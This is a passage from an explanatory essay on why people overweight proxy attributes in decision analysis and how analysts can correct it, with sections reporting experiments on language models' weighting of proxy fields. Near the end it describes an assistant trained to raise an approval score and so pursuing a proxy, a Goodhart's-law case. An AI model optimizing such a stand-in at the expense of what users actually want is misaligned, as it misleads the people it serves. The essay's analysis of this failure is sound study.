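Changing the proxy's description would help show why people overweight it. Suppose the analyst describes one policy as "cutting toxic emissions" and another as "running the plant's filters on more days", and forecasts 3,000 fewer cases for each. A minister who relies on the importance of health should give both proxies the same weight, as long as she recognizes that both concern health, while one who relies on her dislike of pollution should give more weight to "cutting toxic emissions". Marttunen and colleagues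 report some evidence that labels affect the weights of objectives, but it doesn't concern proxies.

People may also overweight proxies either by mistake or because of what they think a weight means. Kahneman and Frederick described an intuitive slip, which a person may correct on noticing it. But some people may think that a weight *should* express general importance. Monat reports that more than 61% of participants preferred importance weights to swing weights, and that people found swing weights confusing. Monat speculates that changing a weight with the range feels like admitting that one's values depend on the situation. Someone who thinks weights should express general importance would have no slip to correct until she accepted a different idea of what a weight is.

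### Weights in 61 real cases

Students judging imaginary policies have little reason to think hard about their weights. To see whether the biases appear in practice, Marttunen and colleagues collected 230 sets of weights, from individuals and groups, across 61 environmental and energy cases in 25 countries. The most common subjects were water management (22 cases) and energy planning (15). Stakeholders provided the weights in 33 cases and experts in 17.

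They found a pattern they call asymmetry bias in hierarchies where some broad objectives had many more parts than others. In 71% of 103 sets of weights, the average part of the objective with the fewest parts received more weight than the average part of the objective with the most. In about a third of the sets, these two objectives received roughly equal total weight. An objective's only proxy would therefore tend to get more weight than one of five proxies for another objective. This isn't necessarily an error, because having more parts doesn't make an objective more important.

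They found no support for the equalizing bias. Across 96 sets of weights on broad objectives, the lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and only 5% of the sets were close to equal. But these results rule out only a strong version of the bias. If people's considered weights would have ranged from 0.05 to 0.65, the bias could have moved them a long way toward equality and still produced these averages.

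The result most like proxy bias comes from the 31 cases with both environmental and economic objectives. The environmental objectives received an average weight of 0.38 and the economic ones 0.22, and the environmental weight was higher in 77% of the sets. Costs are usually measured in money, but Marttunen and colleagues note that environmental studies often use proxies, and they mention overweighted proxies as a possible reason for the gap.

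The low weight on cost has many other possible explanations. Many of the participants worked for organizations with an environmental mission, and few would have had to pay for the projects. Some people refuse on principle to trade nature for money. Costs may also have differed little between the options, in which case a low weight would be correct. Weights can be odd even without a clear proxy. In a case about wind farms, one stakeholder gave seven times as much weight to a one-point difference in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, as to a €117 million difference in investment costs.

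The study does not test proxy bias. Marttunen and colleagues recorded the structure of each hierarchy, the weighting method and the source of the weights, but not whether each attribute was natural, constructed or a proxy. Recording the type of attribute would have allowed a rough comparison, although published cases rarely contain enough information to work out a proxy's implied weight.

Still, the cases give some reason to expect the bias in practice. Nearly all the papers that described their procedure used hierarchical weighting, which can pass an objective's weight down to its proxies. Whether this happened would depend on how clearly the analysts explained the ranges when people weighted the broad objectives. Marttunen and colleagues say those ranges easily become vague.

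### How much depends on the 1987 experiment

There is much more evidence that people neglect ranges than that they overweight proxies. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite several studies for splitting bias but only the 1987 experiment for proxy bias. Marttunen and colleagues also rely on that experiment alone. Neither review mentions an attempt to replicate it, and none seems to have become well known by 2026, though one may exist in a thesis or under another name. EconPapers, an index of economics research, listed only 14 citations of the 1987 paper in March 2025. The index misses work outside its own collection, but the low count suggests that economists haven't followed up the experiment much.

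The two reviews also cite no experiment that varies how strongly a proxy is linked to its objective, so the prediction that the bias is greatest for weak proxies remains an inference from range experiments. They cite none that measures proxy bias among people making a real decision either, which makes it hard to say how experience matters. Huberman and Jiang found that people with more expertise were less inclined to divide resources equally, so a regulator who knows how a ton of pollutant affects health might weight emissions better than a student would. But the regulator may also have spent years working to emissions targets and come to treat cutting emissions as the goal.

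## How can the overweighting be prevented or corrected?

If people set a proxy's weight without using the forecast, warning them to be careful probably won't help much. The analyst can do more by changing the question so that nobody has to weight the proxy. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt advise analysts to avoid proxies or, failing that, to model how the proxy affects the fundamental objective and ask for weights on the objective. An analyst who must ask for a weight on the proxy can apply their weaker advice for range insensitivity, which is to state the range and check the answers with a second method.

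### Replacing the proxy

At the power plant, the analyst would list the expected cases of illness under each plan instead of the tons removed. The health scientist forecasts each plan separately, so she can use facts that the tonnage doesn't reflect. Suppose two plans each remove 20,000 tons, one in summer and the other in winter, when still air traps the pollutant over the town. If the winter plan prevents 2,000 cases and the summer plan 800, the winter plan is worth $18 million more to the minister, despite the equal tonnage. If nobody can estimate the number of cases, the analyst can describe several levels of illness in words, as long as an expert can predict which level each plan would lead to.

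A direct scale doesn't remove range insensitivity, since the minister could still give a range of 4,000 to 7,000 cases the weight of 0.6 that suits a range of 0 to 10,000. But the analyst can catch the mistake more easily, by asking the minister what she would pay to reduce cases from 7,000 to 4,000.

### Modeling the link

If there are too many plans to forecast the health effects of each one, or the plant's operator reports only tons, the analyst can keep the tons as data and calculate their weight from the minister's value for a case and the health scientist's forecast.

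The minister values each 1,000 cases avoided at $15 million, so the $80 million plan is worth its cost only if it avoids more than about 5,300 cases (80 ÷ 15 = 5.33 thousand). The health scientist expects 3,000, so the minister should reject the plan. Her advisers, who might otherwise argue about whether health matters more than money, can use this calculation to argue about whether the cut would prevent 5,300 cases, and doctors can contribute hospital records and exposure studies.

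Disagreements about values don't disappear, because the break-even number depends on what a case is worth:

| Value of preventing one case | Cases the $80 million plan must prevent | Decision if it prevents 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 8,000 | Reject |
| $15,000 | 5,333 | Reject |
| $30,000 | 2,667 | Accept |
| $45,000 | 1,778 | Accept |

A minister who values preventing a case at $15,000 and a colleague who values it at $45,000 will agree to reject the plan if it prevents 1,000 cases and to accept it if it prevents 6,000. If it prevents between 1,778 and 5,333, they will disagree however good the science is. With the calculation, they can at least see whether they disagree about the science or about the value of preventing a case.

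### When the link is poorly known

Modeling can help the minister decide, despite the common objection that nobody knows the link well enough. Her forecast only needs to be good enough to show which side of 5,333 cases the plan falls on. If the studies range from 1,000 to 4,500 cases, she can reject the plan without settling which study is right.

The uncertainty matters more when the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point. Suppose 3,000 and 7,000 cases are equally likely. The expected number is 5,000, so on present evidence she should reject the plan. A new study that settled the question would have a 50% chance of showing 7,000 cases. She would then accept the plan and gain $25 million, since the illness avoided would be worth $105 million. The study is therefore worth up to $12.5 million to her. Asking her to weight emissions directly wouldn't reduce the uncertainty.

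Modeling also takes time, and may not be worth it for a small decision. A rough model is often enough, and the analyst can start with whatever link the health scientist can sketch in an afternoon. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt pass on advice from Donald MacGregor, a specialist in expert judgment, to break an estimate into parts when the whole is highly uncertain, and to use more than one breakdown and several estimators for each part. If two quick models both give fewer than 4,000 cases, a third is unlikely to change the decision.

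### Experts' influence on the result

An expert who wants the $80 million plan to go ahead only has to forecast 5,400 cases. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt found only anecdotal evidence that people skew estimates toward an option they prefer, but they consider all motivational biases like this one hard to correct.

Well-intentioned experts can also distort a forecast. Environmental risk assessors often deliberately choose cautious estimates, and the safety margins multiply. Suppose the health scientist estimates how the pollutant spreads, how much of it people breathe, and how ill it makes them, and raises each estimate by 30% to be safe. Her forecast of 3,000 cases becomes about 6,600, and the plan passes. She should give her best estimate at every step and leave caution to the minister, because the utility function already includes the minister's attitude to risk.

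Montibeller and von Winterfeldt suggest using several experts with different points of view and testing their estimates with imaginary bets. An expert who says the number of cases is equally likely to be above or below 3,000 should be equally willing to bet on either side. Most experts prefer one side, and the analyst can then persuade them to move the estimate. The article also describes a procedure from a risk study of nuclear power plants. The experts discussed the issue, studied it separately, and met again to compare their methods. Each then gave a probability distribution in private. The experts discussed their disagreements and revised their answers if necessary, and the analysts averaged the results without requiring a consensus.

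The analyst could also collect the forecasts before anyone calculates the break-even number, so that the experts don't know which forecast would save the plan. These steps don't make the experts neutral, but other scientists can challenge a published forecast of 5,400 cases, which they can't do with a guess that the minister made in her head.

### Does predicting the objectives first reduce error?

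The main evidence for separating prediction from value is a simulation in *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* (2006), by John Butler, James Dyer and Jianmin Jia. Their two-step method is for someone who, like the car buyer, has a ready-made list of attributes. She first identifies her objectives, perhaps enjoyable driving and low running costs. She then builds one model that predicts each objective from the attributes, and another that weights the objectives. In the simulation, this produced less error than weighting the attributes directly, unless there were few attributes and objectives.

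How far this applies to proxy bias depends on the simulated person's errors, which Butler, Dyer and Jia don't specify in their abstract. Jia, Fischer and Dyer assumed judgments that were "unbiased but subject to random error" in an earlier simulation of weighting methods, *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998). If the 2006 simulation made the same assumption, it left out proxy bias, because that bias pushes nearly everyone's answers in the same direction.

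A simple calculation suggests why the number of objectives could matter when errors are random. Suppose any single judgment is typically off by 20%. In the two-step method, an attribute's effect on one objective and that objective's weight are multiplied together, and their errors combine to about 28%. For an attribute that serves one objective, the two-step method is therefore worse than a direct weight. But if the attribute serves four objectives equally, independent errors partly cancel when the analyst adds the four products, and the total is off by only about 14%. With two objectives, the methods tie at 20%. (This assumes that a direct weight is no harder to judge when an attribute serves more objectives, which is generous to direct weighting.)

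The simulation's exception for small problems is a poor reason to weight a proxy directly. The minister's problem is small, so weighting emissions directly might slightly reduce her random error, but it also introduces a bias that makes her weight more than three times too high. An extra 8 percentage points of random error is minor compared with that bias.

### Stating what the proxy does before asking for a weight

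The analyst may still need a weight on emissions, perhaps because a regulation defines the decision in tons. She could then say, "Cutting emissions from 50,000 tons to 10,000 would prevent about 3,000 of the 7,000 cases we expect. What is the most you would pay for that?" She should avoid asking how important emissions are compared with cost.

This is the weakest remedy because it works only if the minister uses the information. The experiments on range insensitivity give a rough idea of how much she might use it. With swing weights, people made about 62% of the adjustment they should have made. If she adjusts that much for the number of cases, she will value the full cut at about $85 million and still accept the $80 million plan. Monat reports that in Fischer's experiments the figure for tradeoff methods ranged from 63% to 78%. At 63% she would value the cut at $84 million and accept the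 plan, while at 78% she would value it at $68 million and reject the plan.

A cross-check can catch some of the remaining error. If the minister gives emissions a weight of 0.6, the analyst can point out that this means paying up to $150 million for the full cut, or $50,000 for each case prevented. If she has already said that preventing a case is worth $15,000, she can see the contradiction and decide which answer to change. The check has to be in cases, because asking what she would pay to remove another 1,000 tons might only bring out the same bias.

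### Errors in tradeoff questions

Tradeoff questions are a useful check on weights, but they introduce their own errors. In *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002) asked 80 MBA students to evaluate ski vacations on behalf of a company. Bar graphs showed how much the company valued each improvement in price, slope quality, snow, travel time and night life. The students practiced first, could see the graphs throughout, and earned more money for following the company's values closely. Because the researchers had set the correct values, they could measure each error directly.

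In one study, students filled in the price that would make two vacations equally good. They gave the attribute they adjusted, called the matching variable, 46% too much weight, or about 53% of the total instead of the correct 36%. Some groups adjusted slope quality or waiting time at the lift instead of price, and the results were similar, so the problem wasn't specific to money. In a second study, with 60 students and more complicated values, the matching variable received 23% too much weight.

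Huber and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to an attribute when they have to answer in its units. Anchoring may also contribute. A student who sees a $300 vacation and has to price a better one may start at $300 and adjust upward too little. That price undervalues the improvement, so money looks more important than it should.

For the minister, this error pushes in the opposite direction from proxy bias. If she answers in dollars, she may undervalue the cut in emissions. An error as large as the one in the first ski study would roughly double the weight of cost relative to everything else, so a cut worth $45 million to her would come out at about $23 million. An analyst shouldn't count on the two errors canceling, because the size of each is unknown in a new decision.

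Asking people to choose between options instead of matching them is also only a partial solution. When the students chose among three vacations, they no longer gave too much weight to the most important attribute. But they gave 39% too much weight to the difference between the worst and middle levels of the attributes, compared with a nonsignificant 6% in the matching task.

Apart from the matching variable, the matching task reproduced the company's weights very well. This suggests a way to test for proxy bias. The analyst can ask the minister how much she would pay to prevent 3,000 cases of illness, and separately how much she would pay for an emissions cut that prevents 3,000 cases. Dollars are the matching variable in both questions, so both answers should be too low by about the same proportion. If she offers $23 million for the first and $60 million for the second, the difference can't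 come from the matching variable. She is either overweighting emissions or counting another benefit, such as less haze, which the analyst should ask about.

In the ski studies, the matching variable was always the most important attribute, so its importance might have contributed to the error. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*. At Delft University of Technology, they gave 336 people from six European countries a choice of apartments that differed in rent, commute and distance to the shops. In one version of the tradeoff procedure, participants adjusted their most important attribute to match improvements in the others. For example, one person judged that shortening a commute from 15 to 5 kilometers was worth as much as cutting the rent from €1,500 to €1,000. In another version, participants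 adjusted the other attributes to match an improvement in the least important one. A combined version, the best-worst tradeoff, fitted weights to both sets of answers.

| Average weight | Adjusting the most important attribute | Adjusting the others to match the least important | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important attribute | 0.592 | 0.553 | 0.581 |
| Middle attribute | 0.272 | 0.331 | 0.299 |
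| Least important attribute | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

The middle attribute gained weight in the version where people adjusted it. This fits the ski studies and suggests that an attribute doesn't have to be the most important one to gain weight this way. The differences in weight look small, but they changed how apartments ranked. Sun and colleagues ranked simulated apartments with each set of weights, and agreement between the rankings from the first two versions averaged only 0.69, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

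Sun and colleagues conclude that the combined version reduces anchoring, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the bias. They didn't know anyone's true weights, and a method that fits both sets of answers will tend to produce weights between those implied by each set, whether or not the true weights lie there. The combined version also needs more questions when there are many attributes.

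Still, asking in both directions takes little effort and is informative. The analyst can ask the minister what she would pay to prevent 3,000 cases, and then how many cases a $45 million plan would have to prevent to be worth the money. The first question probably leads her to undervalue a case and the second to overvalue it. If she answers $23 million and 2,000 cases, she has valued a case at about $7,700 and then at $22,500, and the analyst should ask more questions before using either number.

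### Fitting the scale to the weight

People resist changing a weight when the list of options changes, so Monat recommends changing the scale instead. He would use ordinary importance weights with a global scale, which runs from the worst to the best level in the person's experience or imagination.

In his example, three televisions cost $5,050, $5,075 and $5,200. If the cheapest scores 10 and the most expensive scores 0, a difference of $150 covers the whole scale. But the buyer considers $4,000 an excellent price and $6,000 a terrible one. If those prices score 10 and 0 instead, the televisions score 4.75, 4.63 and 4.00, so price has little effect on the choice even if its weight is high.

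For a proxy, a global scale works only if it measures the objective. The minister's weight of 0.6 was for a range of 0 to 10,000 cases. The full cut covers 0.3 of that range, so she can keep her weight and the cut will come out at the correct $45 million. If she instead used a global scale of 0 to 100,000 tons, the cut of 40,000 tons would cover 0.4 of the range, and with the same weight she would value it at $60 million. Her answer would then depend on where someone happened to set the ends of a scale that has nothing to do with illness.

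Monat's method also requires the minister, when she gives her weight, to have in mind the same endpoints that the analyst uses in the model. The analyst can ensure this by describing the endpoints and asking a swing question about them. Combining swing weights with a global scale corrects for the range only once, provided that the swing covers the whole scale. Monat doubts the combination because he thinks it corrects twice, but the weight measures the value of the full swing, and each option's score measures how much of that swing it achieves.

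### Have researchers tested these remedies on proxy bias?

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite no study that tests a remedy for proxy bias, though one may have been published since. The studies of tradeoff questions used attributes that people could value directly, and the 2006 simulation had no human participants.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call proxy bias difficult to correct, meaning that it tends to resist logic, training, tools and splitting the judgment into parts. Yet modeling the link between the proxy and the objective is a way of splitting the judgment, and it closely resembles their treatment for base rate neglect, the habit of ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is in a particular case. They consider that error easy to correct because an analyst can ask for the base rate separately and then combine the judgments. There seems to be no reason to expect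 the same approach to work less well for proxy bias, as long as someone can supply the forecast.

The third remedy would be the easiest to test. Researchers could repeat the 1987 experiment and tell half the participants the number of cases prevented just before they weight emissions. If those participants came much closer than the others to their implied weights, the reminder would be worth using.

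Testing the other two is harder because nobody weights the proxy, so there is no weight to compare with the implied one. The ski studies suggest a solution. Researchers could tell participants how much a government values preventing a case of illness, give everyone the same health forecast, and ask them to choose pollution plans on the government's behalf. Some participants would weight emissions directly, while others would weight illness and let the analyst apply the forecast. The researchers would know which plan was correct.

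## Do language models weight proxies by what they predict?

No well-known experiment on people has varied how well a proxy predicts its objective. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) varied this for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models relied on certain fields in a patient's record about equally whether or not those fields predicted the patient's risk.

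### Choosing between two patients

In each prompt, a model had to choose which of two simulated patients to treat first. In the main version, each patient had twelve numeric fields with clinical names. Eight always affected the patient's true risk, and the other four were proxies, whose values shifted with a group label that never appeared in the prompt. Wu and Xiao controlled how much the proxies added to true risk, from nothing to about a third of its variance. The prompt also listed eighty earlier patients with their risk scores, so the model could work out which fields mattered.

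To measure a model's reliance on the proxies, Wu and Xiao took one patient in each pair and replaced only her proxy values, using those she would have had in the other group. If the model chooses her 60% of the time with one set of values and 40% with the other, its reliance is 20 percentage points. They averaged this over 99 pairs, showing the patients in both orders.

Some reliance on the proxies is correct when they predict risk. For comparison, Wu and Xiao fitted a Bayesian linear regression to the same eighty examples and measured how far its choices moved. The table gives reliance, in percentage points, on proxies with clinical names.

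| | Proxies predict nothing | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the same examples | 0 | 4 | 13 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 21 | 26 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 22 | 25 | 21 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

DeepSeek's 24 points in the first column are entirely error, while its 21 points in the last column are close to what the evidence supports. An audit that checked only whether the proxies affected DeepSeek's choices would not have distinguished the two results.

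Wu and Xiao summarize the pattern with a slope, which is how many points a model's reliance rises for each one-point rise in the regression's. A slope of 1 would match the regression. The average slope for Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen was 0.05. GPT's answers varied more from run to run, and its slope in a repeat measurement was 0.28 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.53). When Wu and Xiao retested DeepSeek and Qwen on two newly generated patient populations, the slopes ranged from −0.09 to 0.22.

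### How this resembles the human error

A slope near zero is what the relative importance model would predict, because on that model people never use the forecast.

The slope is somewhat like the index of range sensitivity, and 0.05 is below even the 0.12 that people scored when they rated importance directly. This doesn't show that the models are worse than people, because the people could see the ranges, while the models had to infer what each field predicted from eighty rows of numbers.

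Wu and Xiao tested no human participants. The nearest human evidence comes from research using Brunswik's lens model, which compares the weight a judge gives each cue with how well that cue predicts the outcome. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) cites a 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth as confirming that people systematically misweight cues by this standard.

### Why the models used fields that predict nothing

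The models seem to have partly treated a higher number as a sign of greater need. To test this, Wu and Xiao divided each proxy into four bands and showed them either as "level 1" to "level 4" or as arbitrary two-letter codes. Both displays carried the same information, and the proxies still predicted nothing. Every model relied on the proxies more with levels than with codes: 9 points with levels and −2 with codes for Claude, 27 and 10 for Qwen, 7 and 2 for GPT, and 10 and 5 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's difference could be due to chance.

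The proxies' names also affected how much the models relied on them. In a version without examples, the prompt told the models that higher values meant greater severity. Wu and Xiao then gave the proxies names about neighborhoods and occupations, such as "community health index", without changing the numbers. Reliance fell by 21 points for Claude, 15 for GPT, 9 for Qwen and 7 for DeepSeek. Part of this drop is reasonable, since a healthier community suggests less need. The models may also have learned in training to be careful with information linked to social groups, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

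Models can largely ignore an attribute that is plainly irrelevant to the decision. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models from four families choose between options with four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. They fitted a regression to each model's choices to find which attribute contributed most to each choice. When the options were drugs and one attribute was packaging symmetry or the thickness of the label's border, that attribute contributed most in only 1 to 2% of choices.

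Those ratings were ordered too, so order alone doesn't make a model use an attribute. The proxies in Wu and Xiao's study had names that sound medically relevant, like "oxidative stress ratio". Perhaps the models weight a field by how relevant its name sounds, which would be close to judging it by general importance. However, Freedman and Toni's result doesn't show that packaging had no influence, because an attribute can have some influence without ever being the main driver.

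Another explanation is that, with twelve fields, the models simply added up all the numbers. That would be an extreme case of equal weighting, with no special attraction to proxies. When the proxies were useless, the models ranked 30 to 38% of pairs wrongly, compared with 2% for the regression, so they had evidently learned little about the useful fields either. Adding up the numbers would produce a flat row in the table, because Wu and Xiao used the same patients at every level of predictive strength. It would also help explain why codes reduced reliance, since a model can't add up codes.

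GPT's results with six fields fit this explanation. It ranked only 9% of those pairs wrongly, and its reliance on useless proxies was 7 points instead of 29. But learning the task better doesn't always reduce reliance. Across Claude's conditions, Wu and Xiao found only a weak relationship between ranking error and reliance once they accounted for the number of fields.

The way the models had to answer may also have contributed to their reliance on proxies. Claude had to choose almost immediately, and Qwen's step-by-step reasoning was turned off in the main comparison. But GPT reasoned before answering and still relied heavily on the useless proxies. These results don't show what a model would do if it could write code and run the regression itself.

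### How it differs from the 1987 finding

Wu and Xiao use "proxy" in the sense common in law and fairness research, to mean an input that tracks a protected attribute such as race. Their four fields are proxies for membership of a hidden group, whereas emissions are a proxy for illness. The comparison is still useful because, when the fields do predict risk, a model should use them only as far as they predict it, just as emissions should count only as far as they predict illness.

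The studies also judged error by different standards. Fischer and colleagues compared each person's weight on emissions with the weight implied by her own answers about illness. Wu and Xiao compared the models with the rule that generated the risk scores and with the regression. They didn't measure how much weight a model gives an objective such as avoiding illness, so they couldn't test whether it carries that weight over to a proxy. A model could fail their test just by misjudging which fields predict risk.

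The models also relied on proxies too much in some cases and too little in others, depending on the proxies' names and strength. In the version without examples, Wu and Xiao made the proxies predictive and gave them the neighborhood and occupation names. With twelve fields, the true rule supported a reliance of 10 points, but Claude's was about zero. Carrying over an objective's weight can't explain this shortfall.

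### Real hospital records

In a separate task, Claude used records of patients discharged from US hospitals to choose which of two patients should get a follow-up call first. Two fields, the patient's insurer and the source of the admission, had no weight in the rule that generated the risk scores. Replacing them with values drawn to represent the other racial group changed Claude's choices by only 0.2 points on average. This is weak evidence that Claude ignores insurers, because the replacement left nearly all the patients in the same broad insurance category.

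Wu and Xiao then changed a patient's insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a private insurer, to Medicaid, the US public program for people with low incomes. They also gave Medicaid a positive weight in the rule and recalculated the risk scores in the examples. Under the new rule, Claude's choices should have shifted 10 points toward the patient, but they shifted 40.

The patients' records were real, but Wu and Xiao had added Medicaid's predictive value themselves. The result therefore shows that Claude can overreact to a field that predicts the outcome, but it doesn't show how much weight a hospital should give to insurance. Insurers have no natural order, so reading higher values as greater need can't fully explain the models' errors. This task covered one model and one dataset, and the study as a whole is a preprint based mostly on simulated patients.

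### What corrected the error

In a check with Claude and six fields, Wu and Xiao stated the rule by putting every field's weight in the prompt. Claude's reliance on useless proxies fell to exactly zero, and it made almost no ranking errors. This resembles the advice to calculate a proxy's weight instead of having the decision maker judge it, though anyone who knows all the weights can rank the patients without a language model.

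Wu and Xiao adjusted the eighty examples so that each proxy had no correlation with the risk scores, but Claude still relied on the proxies. Its reliance was 22 points with clinical names and 16 with the neighborhood and occupation names, compared with −1 for the regression.

Replacing ordered values with codes reduced reliance on the proxies in at least three of the models, but only in a test where the proxies were useless. If a field is predictive, codes might make a model miss information it should use. Wu and Xiao list this among the things still to test.

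### Do models adjust to an attribute's range?

As of October 2026, no study seems to have given language models the range test that von Nitzsch and Weber gave people. Researchers could run this test with the job seeker's decision by asking a model for its weights before and after adding the better-paid jobs.

The nearest evidence is about how models respond to the size of an outcome. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models rated how the outcomes of gambles would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). When they rated outcomes one at a time, each further increase in the amount changed their ratings less. When they could see other outcomes or their own earlier ratings, their ratings changed almost linearly with the amount. A model asked to rate two improvements separately may therefore underestimate how much larger one is than the other, and showing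 both together might help.

Other studies measure how much price and quality affect a model's choice of product. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested ten models and found that they preferred lower prices and higher quality, but how strongly they did so changed with the context. A cue that framed the purchase as being for pleasure made Gemma 27B less sensitive to both price and quality, and Qwen 8B more sensitive to both. No type of cue changed all ten models' sensitivities the way it changes people's.

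Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models shop online for one of two similar products. Customer ratings, which are a proxy for quality, changed people's choices by 5 points, and price changed them by 9.4. Ratings, prices and other cues sometimes changed the models' choices by more than 90 points. Even a small weight can produce a shift this large, so the shifts don't establish that the models overweighted these cues. For example, a perfectly consistent shopper with a slight preference for cheaper products would always buy the cheaper of two otherwise equal ones. In the main experiment the models also had no information about what their user wanted, so there was no correct weight to compare theirs with.

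### Repeating the 1987 experiment on a model

Researchers could test proxy bias directly by asking a model about both illness and emissions, as the 1987 experiment did with people. They could ask whether a government should pay a given sum to reduce cases of illness from 7,000 to 4,000, and repeat the question with many sums. The sum that the model accepts half the time is its price for the reduction. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) used this method to find how much six models would accept on a user's behalf for various inconveniences. The price of an hour's wait ranged from €0.20 to €11.09.

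In a new conversation, the researchers would ask about cutting emissions from 50,000 tons to 10,000. The prompt would say that the cut lowers cases from 7,000 to 4,000 and has no other benefit. If the model would pay up to $45 million for that reduction in cases but up to $90 million for the cut in emissions, it gives emissions twice their implied weight relative to cost. Unlike in 1987, anchoring on the first answer can't explain the difference, because the model has no access to the earlier conversation.

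They would then change the forecast but keep the number of tons the same. The table shows what a model might pay for the full cut in emissions if it values preventing each case at $15,000.

| Cases the cut prevents | Correct price | If it carries over the weight on illness | If it always uses a price that suits 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | $90 million | $150 million | $45 million |
| 3,000 | $45 million | $150 million | $45 million |
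| 1,000 | $15 million | $150 million | $45 million |
| 0 | $0 | $150 million | $45 million |

The third column would show the human error in its simplest form. The last column would be closer to what Wu and Xiao found, with too much weight on weak proxies and too little on strong ones.

A model's choices are better evidence of how much weight it gives each attribute than its own account of what mattered. Freedman and Toni found that the attribute a model named as most important matched the main driver of its choice only 61% of the time. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the measured influence on models' choices, but no more than 0.7% of their stated reasons mentioned it. One model mentioned the hotel's brand in 55% of its reasons, although brand accounted for only 2% of the influence across the models.

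Wording could also create a false difference between the two prices. Cedro and colleagues found that GPT-4o's price for an hour's wait fell from €5.32 to €2.49 when they wrote the request in the first person. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) suggests that models may give more weight to attributes with longer descriptions. The question about emissions is longer because it includes a forecast. The researchers should use several wordings of similar length, and count a difference between illness and emissions as bias only if it is clearly larger than the differences between wordings.

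A high price for emissions might also mean only that the model gives little weight to money. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how large a price premium a marketing cue can offset, says such figures must be interpreted alongside the model's sensitivity to price. Dividing the price for emissions by the price for illness largely removes this problem, because giving little weight to money should raise both prices.

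The researchers should also ask the model, in a separate conversation, how many cases the cut would prevent. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) distinguishes whether a model can identify a cue from how strongly the cue influences its judgment. If a model correctly answers 1,000 in one version and 6,000 in another but would pay the same for both cuts, it can report the forecast but doesn't use it to value the cut. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) found a similar gap when models compared two entities on a numerical attribute. Superficial cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than the numbers those models gave when asked, while larger models' choices followed their own numbers more closely. Current models might therefore do better on this test than Wu and Xiao's results suggest.

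Finally, half the prompts could state the forecast and the other half could list eighty past cases from which the model has to infer it. If the price follows the forecast only when the prompt states it, the models have trouble inferring the link from past cases. If the price stays flat in both versions, they fail to use the link even when they have it, as people seem to have done in 1987.

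## What happens when an AI assistant pursues a measurable stand-in?

A tenant looking for a quiet flat asks an AI assistant for help. Listings rarely state how loud a bedroom is at night, so the assistant ranks the flats by their distance from the nearest main road, which it can read from a map. Distance is a proxy for quiet, and proxies can mislead her in three ways. She may give the distances too much weight. If she leaves the weighting to the assistant, it may get it wrong. The assistant's developer may also have trained it to raise a measurable score, such as how often users approve of its suggestions, in which case it pursues a proxy in everything it does, including the search for flats.

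### Who weighs the distance

Some invented numbers illustrate how large the tenant's own mistake could be. Bedrooms in her city range from 35 to 65 decibels at night, and she would pay $10 a month for each decibel less, so the full range is worth $300 a month to her. The flats on her list are between 20 and 500 meters from a main road, and the farthest is expected to be 10 decibels quieter than the nearest, which is worth $100 a month. If she gives distance the weight she should give quiet, she will pay up to $300 a month for the extra 480 meters. She would turn down a flat 20 meters from the road at $1,000 a month for one 500 meters away at $1,200, and be $100 a month worse off because she would pay $200 more for quiet worth $100 to her.

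An assistant could make readers more likely to give distance too much weight by sorting a list by distance and labeling it "quietest first". The label suggests that someone has already predicted how noisy each option will be.

It is unclear whether anyone has tested this with an assistant. The bias may be weaker or stronger when a machine recommends flats than in the 1987 experiment. Researchers could easily test this by showing one group the distances and another the noise levels those distances predict, then comparing how much extra rent each group accepts for the same flats.

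If the tenant says only that quiet matters most to her, the assistant has to choose the weight. Wu and Xiao's audit of language models gives some reason for concern, because the models relied on certain fields about equally whether or not the fields predicted anything. The tenant also can't see the weight, so she can't notice that she is paying $30 for a decibel she values at $10. But an assistant can look up a noise map or read reviews of the building, so it has a better forecast than most tenants.

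Both errors are mistakes in weighting, and modeling how distance relates to noise corrects them. Training an assistant to pursue a proxy adds another problem, because pursuing the proxy can change that relationship.

### When pursuing a proxy breaks the link

This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) gives the common version, that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The environment minister would face this problem if the plant's engineers focused on the tons that were cheapest to remove, because her forecast was based on other plans.

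David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of the problem in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), including one they call regressional. Suppose a website scores flats for quietness, with an average of 50, and the errors in its scores vary as much as true quietness does. If both follow bell curves, flats that score 90 have an average true quietness of only 70, because a very high score is usually partly due to luck. A correct weight remains correct, because the implied weight is based on the average outcome at each level of the proxy and so already allows for the luck.

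The remaining forms do upset it, because they make the old forecast wrong:

| Form | What happens to the tenant |
|---|---|
| Extremal | The assistant searches the whole region and finds a flat 3 kilometers from any main road, beside a railway yard. The forecast came from flats within 500 meters. |
| Causal | Flats far from main roads were quieter partly because they were newer and had thick windows. A developer then builds thin-walled flats on a back street. |
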